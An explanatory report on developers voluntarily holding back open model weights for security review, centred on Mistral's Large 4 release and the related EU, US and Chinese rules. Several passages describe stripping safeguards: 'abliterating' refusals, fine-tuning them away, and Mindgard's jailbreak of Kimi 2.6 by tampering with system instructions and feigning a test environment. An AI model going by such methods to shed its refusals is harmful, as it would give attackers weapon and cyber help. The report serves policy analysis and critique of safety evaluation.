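# Voluntary holds on AI model weights pending a security review

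## What does it mean to hold model weights pending a security review?

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A developer places a voluntary hold on weights when it plans to publish them but chooses to finish a security review first, though no law requires it to wait. In October 2026, the French AI company Mistral began selling online access to its new model, Mistral Large 4, but withheld the weights. It promised to publish them by the end of the month and to spend the time until then on security testing. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, placed a similar hold in July 2025 on a model it had planned to release within days.

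### Weights, API access and guardrails

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Training gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the replies, and the adjusted numbers hold the model's abilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says models usually have billions of these numbers. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion, and Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

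A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary external drive. Producing that file is expensive, copying it costs almost nothing, and running the model falls somewhere in between. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that compressed versions would run on four to eight data-centre processors, which is more than a home computer has but within reach of a company or anyone else able to rent such machines.

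A developer can let people use a model without handing over its weights. With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive only the replies. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can filter requests, log them and cut users off. Anthropic offers its Claude models this way. According to CBS News, this arrangement helped Anthropic discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it banned the accounts and reported them.

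In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. "Open weight" differs from "open source", which means that a program's source code is publicly available, although some models are both. A bank or a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and keep sensitive data on its premises, as Silicon UK pointed out. Users can also do work that a provider's filters would block. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly classified its analysis of the attack as an attack.

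Those safeguards, or guardrails, come in two forms. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model tends to decline certain requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that tendency too. Filters are separate programs on the developer's servers that inspect requests and replies, and they are not included in the download. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) relays a warning from Mistral that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host themselves, and that those customers have to build their own.

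Refusal training carries over, but people who hold the weights can undo it. They can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, which Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes as a cheap and easy way to change a model's behaviour. They can also "abliterate" it, which modifies the model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, and a search for the word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Many of those may be variants of the same few systems, so the figure is better evidence that the practice is common than that it does much damage.

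Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is fair when someone sets out to remove them, but less so for ordinary users, who download a model with its refusals intact and have no reason to change them. However, the Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

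Some attacks on guardrails don't require the weights. Mindgard says it took a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. It started by interfering with the system instructions, the standing text that governs how a model responds, and by getting the model to act as if it were in a test environment. People "jailbreak" closed models with similar tricks. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may notice the abuse, close the account and repair the filter, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machine.

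### Why a release cannot be undone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the central difficulty when he delayed the company's open-weight model in July 2025: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025).

Developers hold weights before release because they cannot recall them afterwards. Every downloaded copy is complete, works without contacting the developer, and can itself be copied. If the developer later discovers that the model gives real help with a dangerous task, it can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. The Centre for Future Generations says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A licence helps little, because its terms may restrain an identifiable company but will not stop an anonymous user who ignores them. This would apply to Mistral's Large 4, which the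 company planned to publish under its own licence. If a developer finds a similar danger in a model it offers only through an API, it can switch the model off the same day.

Mistral treats the same permanence as a selling point. Pierre Stock, its vice-president for science, told Journal du Net that publication guarantees that nobody can ever cut off access to the model, because copies of the weights will be all over the internet. That is a good reason to want the weights for a customer who worries that a supplier or a foreign government might withdraw a model. This permanence also means that a review can affect who obtains the weights only if it comes before publication.

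### Four conditions for a hold

A hold is a developer's announced decision to keep back weights it intends to publish until it has finished a stated review. Four things have to be true for the term to apply:

1. The weights exist, so the developer has a trained model that it could publish.
2. The developer intends to publish them and has said so.
3. Release waits on a review that the developer has described, at least in outline.
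4. No law compels the developer to wait.

OpenAI's delay in July 2025 is a good example of such a hold. The company had planned to publish the following week, so the model was more or less ready. Altman announced that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he did not know how long this would take. The Centre for Future Generations called the effort voluntary and noted that it rested on OpenAI's internal framework, with no external oversight.

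Mistral's case is less clear because its review may not have been able to delay the release. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the title uses the model's nickname) reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, which makes the tests sound like a condition of release. Mistral said more loosely that it would release the weights by the end of the month and that outside partners would be testing the model "until then". This wording leaves open whether a bad result could have delayed the release. A review that cannot delay publication may still lead to fixes, but the release does not wait on it in any strong sense.

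Mistral also continued to train the model during the interval, and the version it published had three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than the preview. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) dates the publication to 29 October. It still seems reasonable to call the episode a hold, since Mistral had a working model, had publicly promised to release it and had described a round of testing, though this doesn't establish how much influence the testing had.

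### What a hold is not

Several other kinds of restraint resemble a hold, and news coverage often uses the same words for all of them.

Permanently closed models are the clearest example of what doesn't count as a hold, because there is no planned publication of weights for a review to postpone. Anthropic, for example, routinely keeps Claude's weights private. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That model also belongs to a closed line, so OpenAI delayed a product rather than a release of downloadable weights.

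Developers also delay releases for commercial or engineering reasons. Aidan Clark, who led OpenAI's open-model team, said of the July 2025 delay that the team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis". If that were the only reason, the delay would be ordinary quality control. It counts as a hold because Altman also cited safety tests, but outsiders can't tell from the two statements how much of the time went to each purpose. Mistral's case is similarly unclear because, as Franzen reported, the company also wanted to use the preview period to finish training.

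A staged release widens access in steps, for example from testers to API users to free download. It includes a hold only if one of the steps depends on a security review. Mistral's plan for its own products had no hold because it depended on a product trial instead. Large 4 was to become the default model in those products after A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results.

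Delaying the start of training does not count as a hold, because the weights do not exist yet. Late in 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Finally, a government may request or impose a restriction. iXBT reports that in June 2026 the United States temporarily limited the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A wait under a binding order is not voluntary. An informal request is harder to classify, because the developer can legally refuse but may not feel free to. It is clearer to reserve "hold" for a wait that the developer began on its own initiative, and to record a requested restriction separately, even if the developer was glad to comply.

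### Three meanings of "security review"

Developers and journalists use "security review" for three different activities, and a model can pass one of them while failing another.

A security review most often means a test of how much the model would help someone do things such as break into a network or build a weapon. Mistral's testing in October was of this type. Mistral used red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Reducing moderation makes sense in such a test because people who download the weights will not face the API's filters. Altman's reference to "high-risk areas" suggests that OpenAI meant the same kind of review.

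A security review can also mean checking the files for tampering. An intruder or a dishonest employee could alter or replace the weights between the end of training and the upload. Some formats also allow a file to contain program code that runs when a user loads it. Testing the model's abilities will not reliably reveal any of this. A model can still be dangerous if nobody has tampered with its files.

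The third is a check of the developer's own storage, meant to prevent theft. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company with closed models needs such protection indefinitely, while one that plans to publish its weights needs it only until release. The protection still matters a good deal during a hold, because a thief who copied the weights could spread them before the review was over.

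The security review should cover the model's abilities and whether its files are sound. Secure storage keeps the hold effective, but it doesn't affect whether publishing the weights would be safe.

### What people can still do during a hold

A model can stay in use while its weights are held. In its product notes for 6 October, Mistral listed Large 4 as available in public preview at half price for two weeks, with open weights "coming soon". Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* already compared it with its rivals, using results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which had run the model through its standard tests at a list price of $1.13 per task. Businesses could pay for the model and start building on it three weeks before anyone could download it.

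The hold prevented customers only from running Large 4 on their own machines, retraining it or removing its refusals. They used the model under Mistral's supervision, and Journal du Net reported that the company would monitor the public API and automatically block malicious requests, particularly cyberattacks. During the weeks of the hold, testers chosen by Mistral had access to a less restricted version through a separate, private API.

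A hold therefore postpones harms that depend on having an unsupervised copy of the model. It does much less to prevent harms that people can do through an API, which are not negligible. Mistral says attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models for offensive cyber work, and such a jailbreak would work on Large 4's public API whether or not the weights had been released.

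## What does the law require before weights are published?

Several of the rules described below require a developer to assess a model before publishing its weights or to disclose information about it, and a few let officials restrict a release. None imposes a fixed waiting period before publication. EU law comes closest to requiring the kind of review developers carry out during a hold, and it may have required part of Mistral's review.

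| Rule | Assessment before release? | Disclosure? | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Yes | Mainly to the regulator | Yes, since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Yes, in detail | Report to the regulator, sometimes a public summary | Only through the developer's own risk decision |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers, by their own published method | Public report at release | No |
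| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary federal review | Not to the public | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Possibly, while the weights are still private |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | For some public services | Filing with the authorities | Not aimed at weights |

### The EU's duties on the most capable models

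The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do damage across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it judges to be as capable as those above it.

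Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Act's obligations on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025), about three weeks after OpenAI announced its hold. Article 55 sets no deadline for the tests. Under recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

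Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with details of the architecture and how to use the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a limit that the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeats.

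The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For an open-weight model this power matters mostly before publication. However, the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

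### What signatories of the Code promise to finish first

Article 55 is only a few lines long, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in much more detail how a developer can comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that it creates no legally binding obligations, so developers' binding duties are still those in the Act. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence that they comply. Other developers have to show compliance another way, which means more administrative work and less legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet reported. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

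A signatory has to do three things before it places a model with systemic risk on the market:

1. At least two weeks ahead, it confirms a "framework" that describes how it will measure each risk and what level of risk it will accept.
2. It runs a full assessment. This means identifying the risks, analysing them through tests and other evidence, and deciding whether they are acceptable with a safety margin. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again.
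3. It writes a report on the model, which it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time of release.

Signatories promise to release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, but each developer writes and applies its own acceptance criteria. The AI Office sees the developer's reasoning in the report and can challenge it using its powers under the Act.

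Samwald and colleagues also list a hold among their examples of safety measures: "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". They present it as one way to stage access, alongside limiting an API to vetted users. Signatories may choose other measures, but whatever they choose must suit how they plan to distribute the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer that plans to publish weights would therefore struggle to justify the release by citing filters on its API.

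Signatories must also protect the weights from theft until they publish or delete them, so the Code covers storage throughout a hold. This requirement does not apply if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model, presumably because a thief would then gain little.

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. The model report includes all the test results needed to understand the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore complete a thorough review and satisfy the regulator while publishing very little.

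### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, and the developer must follow it.

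California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers open-weight releases. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't give any official the power to block a release, and a developer that published its report and weights at the same time would comply.

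New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, uses the same thresholds as California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that prohibition and, like California's, requires frameworks and reports, though developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, against 15 days in California. Without the prohibition, New York's law gives the state no more power than California's does to stop developers from publishing weights.

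### The federal review and its exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced models. AP (2026) described it as a voluntary framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote instead that developers could share models 30 days before release. AP's wording sets a maximum review length, while Holmberg's suggests a fixed lead time. In both accounts, developers can decline to take part.

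The review may not cover open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The report is second-hand and hard to check without the framework. It is also unclear how the government would treat a foreign developer such as Mistral, since the reported exemption is for US companies.

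The exemption drew criticism from supporters of open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, acknowledges that open models help competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses, and calls banning them a terrible idea. But it argues that these benefits don't justify exempting them from risk reduction, because ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, carries significant and foreseeable risks. The permanence of an open-weight release is another reason to include them.

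### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of advanced chips and of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The older export regulations, which remain in force, also generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction.

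That exclusion helps a developer only after publication, and the government has shown it is willing to use export law on models whose weights are still private. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

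The directive's legal basis is in dispute because the directive treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Sending the weights themselves abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. The government might therefore have a stronger case for requiring a licence before a developer publishes weights, since publication would make them available in every country. But that requirement would also restrain publication, which the First Amendment protects in many circumstances, and a court would have to decide whether the protection covers model weights.

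American officials have also considered acting against open models from China. An article in Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". It also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Such sanctions could affect who in the United States may host or use a Chinese model, but they would do little to make its developer test it before publishing.

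### China's rules on public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in China. A provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

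A Chinese company that runs a chatbot may need an assessment for it, but publishing the model's weights does not by itself trigger that duty. The assessment may still affect publication, because a company has little reason to publish a model that it could not also offer at home. Officials can also give a company informal instructions that are never made public, so outsiders cannot always tell from the written rules whether a Chinese developer is free to publish.

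### What developers have promised about weights

Governments have also obtained promises from developers, though these promises have no legal force of their own. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to have their systems tested internally and externally before release. According to the White House's fact sheet, they also agreed that it was vital that weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". A developer could keep this promise without waiting, because it requires the company to consider the risks but sets no rule for what to do if they are serious.

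Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The wording on weights concerns theft, with signatories agreeing to invest in safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The commitments on release apply to both open and closed models. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a frontier model, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. This is stronger than the 2023 language, though each company defines its own thresholds. The commitments also define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer with a less advanced model could argue that the commitments don't apply to it.

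The most recent pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could in principle check whether a company had kept a promise to hold its weights. The accord is voluntary, and Mistral is not a party to it.

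### Degrees of voluntariness

A developer can face considerable pressure to wait even when no law requires it. One that has not announced a release date can delay as long as it likes without outsiders knowing. Once it publicly promises a review, dropping the review damages its credibility and may expose it to legal claims if the promise was misleading. If it made the pledge jointly with other companies, governments and competitors may also complain. Signing the EU Code adds more pressure, because the regulator can compare the developer's conduct with what it signed when judging whether it has complied with the Act. An official request carries no formal penalty, but the people making it may be able to hurt the company in other ways, while a binding order legally requires the developer to wait.

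In June 2026, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, and the White House cleared a general launch for 9 July. Officials had not finished designing the new review framework when they made the request.

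There is some evidence that OpenAI participated willingly. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. OpenAI said a phased release made sense because the model's abilities had jumped and the company could not foresee every risk, although it also said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

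The evidence of pressure is stronger. Sam Altman wrote to employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", and OpenAI said publicly that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to Axios's source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI could probably have refused lawfully, but two weeks earlier it had seen Lutnick's department effectively ban two models from its competitor Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to AP that officials were deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

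GPT-5.6 was a closed model, so this was not a hold on weights. But a developer about to publish weights could just as easily receive the same sort of request and might then announce the delay as its own idea, which would make it hard to tell whether the hold was voluntary. Mistral, for example, said that state authorities were among those testing Large 4 before the weights came out. That is consistent with a plan that was entirely Mistral's own, but also with a quiet request from a government that is one of its customers.

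### Did EU law require any part of Mistral's hold?

The European Commission lists Mistral as a full signatory of the Code. The Code's safety chapter applies to Large 4 only if the model counts as having systemic risk, which depends first on how much computation went into its training.

Mistral's description of its hardware allows a rough estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, for about two months. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and two months is about 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The most the cluster could have done in that time is

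3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training runs average well below a cluster's maximum speed. Large 4 would still have passed 10²⁵ operations if its cluster averaged more than about a fifth of that maximum, which is an ordinary level of efficiency. A smaller fraction would have been enough if Mistral used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

A second method gives a smaller margin. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (one used to process a given token) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Some recent large models were trained on that much text, and others on less than half of it. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, which raises the estimate.

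Large 4 therefore probably counts as a model with systemic risk, but this can't be confirmed from the public figures. According to those figures, its training compute is well below the 10²⁶ operations at which the laws in California and New York start to apply.

If the model does count, the deadline for the full assessment depends on when Mistral placed it on the market. Recital 97 of the AI Act lists API access as one way of doing so, alongside direct download. Mistral began selling access to Large 4 on 6 October, and a paid preview open to the public would be hard to describe as internal testing. The assessment was thus due before that date, at the start of the hold. On this reading, EU law required Mistral to review the model before selling access online, but not to wait further before publishing the weights.

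The extra training during the hold complicates this. Mistral reported that the published version scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, up from 28% for the preview. The Code requires a signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One example of such grounds, according to Samwald and colleagues, is further training that materially changes a model's capabilities. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the update and the full assessment behind it before the changed model reaches the market. A gain of 13 percentage points on one benchmark doesn't prove that the risks changed, but together with the cybersecurity improvements Mistral announced, it makes a strong case that a new assessment was due before 29 October.

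It is less clear whether publishing the weights would have required a new assessment if Mistral had left the model unchanged. An argument that relied on API filters would no longer hold once the weights were public. But Mistral had planned an open release from the start, and may already have assumed in its early October assessment that attackers would get the weights. In that case it could have reused the work, since the Code doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The Code is also unclear on whether offering the same model in a new way counts as changing it.

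The Code lets a signatory acting in good faith send the AI Office an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. Counting from 6 October, that period ended on 27 October, the day Journal du Net expected Mistral to publish the weights. The match is probably a coincidence, since three weeks is a natural length for a preview. But a developer using the extension could wait to submit its full report until the day the weights become public, leaving the AI Office no time to act on it beforehand.

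If Large 4 falls below the systemic-risk category, EU law required no security review of it at any stage, and both the testing and the wait were voluntary. If it falls within the category, Mistral had to assess the model before opening the API and probably had to assess the improved version before releasing it. Mistral could still have published the weights on the first day if it had finished the assessment and judged the risks acceptable. The three-week delay and the choice of outside testers therefore appear to have been Mistral's decisions, though the law may already have required some of the testing it did in those weeks.

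## What happened when Mistral held back the weights of Large 4?

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, 23 days after it opened the preview to API users. It published a refusal rate, benchmark scores and statements from security firms alongside them. Journalists who covered the release reported no findings from state authorities and no standard the model had to meet before release.

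### From preview to download

Customers used the preview through Mistral Studio, the company's developer platform, while selected partners used the private API. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, which closely follows Mistral's announcement, describes the partners' version as the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

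Mistral could have reduced moderation by switching off the filters around the model, retraining it to refuse less, or both. "Expanded capabilities" could mean extra training on hacking tasks, or simply the abilities that appear once a model stops refusing. If Mistral only switched off the filters, its partners tested roughly what an ordinary downloader would get, but if it also retrained the model to refuse less, they tested something closer to what a determined attacker could make from the weights.

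The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reported that Mistral had promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Several outlets gave the date as 27 October, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* said that the company had confirmed it. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, under a licence that lets anyone retrain the model and use it commercially but requires a separate agreement from companies that want to offer it as a service. The release still met the end-of-month deadline, and the press gave no reason for the two-day delay. It could reflect a late finding, but a slow upload or a marketing decision would explain it just as well.

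CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that the released version was an upgrade that followed testing with governments and corporate users, and that the testing had helped improve its performance. This is the most direct public statement that outside testers influenced the model, but it leaves open whether they also made it safer to publish.

### Who tested the model?

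In early October Mistral described its testers only by type: cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. It named some of them when it released the weights. The first statement in its release post is from Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, which had tested Large 4 on its own benchmark for analysing the security of source code. The firm found that the model matched other leading cyber models on recall, the share of real flaws in a test that a model finds, at an attractive cost. It also liked being able to customise the model and run it for clients with strict rules about where their data is kept.

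Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, got early access to a version of Large 4 specialised for cybersecurity. ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité* reports that the firm plans to use the model to investigate real attacks and to run penetration tests, authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. Its experts will send Mistral feedback to improve the model. When Orange announced the agreement on 29 October, it may already have tested Large 4 during the hold, or it may have been just starting. Thomas pointed out in *Orange s’allie à Mistral* that the announcement contained no measured gain in detection or speed.

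Both firms wanted to know how useful the model is to defenders. Mistral described its work with security vendors since the preview similarly, as a test of the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". Such a test can reveal dangerous abilities, because a model that reproduces vulnerabilities well for a defender can do the same for an attacker. But a firm that wants to know whether a product will help its analysts has little reason to work out how much it would help a criminal group. Both firms also hope to use the model in their work for clients, which gives them a commercial interest in it.

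Laurence (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, described the tests as having a broader purpose, to examine the model's capabilities and risks before wider distribution. Some testers may well have done this, but if so, their conclusions did not reach the press.

The state authorities are the hardest to identify. In January, the French defence ministry signed an agreement with Mistral that the ministry's AI agency, Amiad, manages. This makes the ministry a plausible tester, but there is no public evidence that it took part. According to news.at, Mistral said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing open and closed models to better understand their cyber capabilities. That describes a general programme and doesn't establish that ENISA examined Large 4 before 29 October or approved its release. The lack of reported findings isn't evidence that the authorities found nothing wrong, because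 an authority could have given Mistral its findings in private or published them somewhere the press overlooked.

The accounts of the October announcement cover who would test the model and what access they would have, but not what result would have made Mistral delay or cancel the release. Clubic reported that Mistral had promised to describe its safety tests, the model's architecture and the later stages of its training. That fuller account could explain the criteria and clarify the model's legal status. news.at noted that Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies Large 4 under EU rules. Mistral lists the predecessor, Large 3, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model".

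News.at reported that Mistral acknowledged Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards accordingly. iXBT wrote that Mistral was modifying them based on live monitoring, which suggests that at least some of the evidence came from traffic on Mistral's own servers. It is unclear whether Mistral changed only its filters or also the refusal training built into the weights that people download. Neither outlet linked a particular change to a particular reviewer.

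### What the refusal rate measures

The safety figure Mistral featured most prominently was an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests. A refusal rate is the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model declines. Mistral took the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests that a person might type into a chatbot. AgentHarm contains tasks for a model that can use tools, so a model that complies starts carrying out the task rather than just writing an answer.

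The preview had refused about 95% of the same requests. Among the other open models in the comparison, which Mistral ran itself, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

The improvement on the preview, from 95% to 96.6%, is small. Mistral's caption doesn't give the number of prompts, but on a list of 100 the rise would mean one or two more refusals. The remaining 3.4% matters more than its size suggests, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Running a fixed list once doesn't measure how well the model resists a person who keeps trying for a week, as Mindgard did with Kimi 2.6.

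A more serious limitation is that the test measures the model as Mistral shipped it. The refusal rate is a fair guide to how an unmodified copy responds. But an abliterated copy will usually keep most of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so whether the original refused 51% or 97% of the time hardly affects what a capable attacker could do with the download.

To show that, Mistral would need to report how well Large 4 performs on offensive tasks after someone has removed its refusals, which is what worst-case testing aims to measure. The partners' version was suited to this test because it had reduced moderation, but coverage of the release does not include a result.

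### What the Cyber Index measures

Mistral also reported that the released model scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code, reproduce them to prove they are real, and patch them without breaking the software. A high score indicates ability rather than safety, because although patching mainly helps defenders, attackers also need to find and trigger flaws.

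Tom's Hardware broke down the preview's score of 50 into its three tests. The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, in which a model reproduces a real vulnerability in open-source software and then fixes it. It scored 51% on CWE-Bench-AA and only 16% on DeepsecBench-AA. The three scores average just under 50, and CyberGym-E2E-AA contributes more than half of their total.

That result depends on whether models decline tasks as well as on their skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on CyberGym-E2E-AA and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. Both models declined some of the index's tasks, which lowered their totals to 33 and 29. GPT-6 Astra beat the Large 4 preview on the other two tests, with 63% against 51% and 37% against 16%. The index therefore ranks Large 4 above some models that are probably better at security work when they don't decline it.

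Mistral treats this willingness as an advantage and says the model's built-in guardrails can tell defensive requests from malicious ones. This is how it can advertise both a high refusal rate and fewer unnecessary refusals. However, a request to reproduce a vulnerability can look the same from a defender or an attacker, and an attacker can claim to be a defender. Test sets made up mostly of openly malicious requests are a weak check on whether a model can handle such deception.

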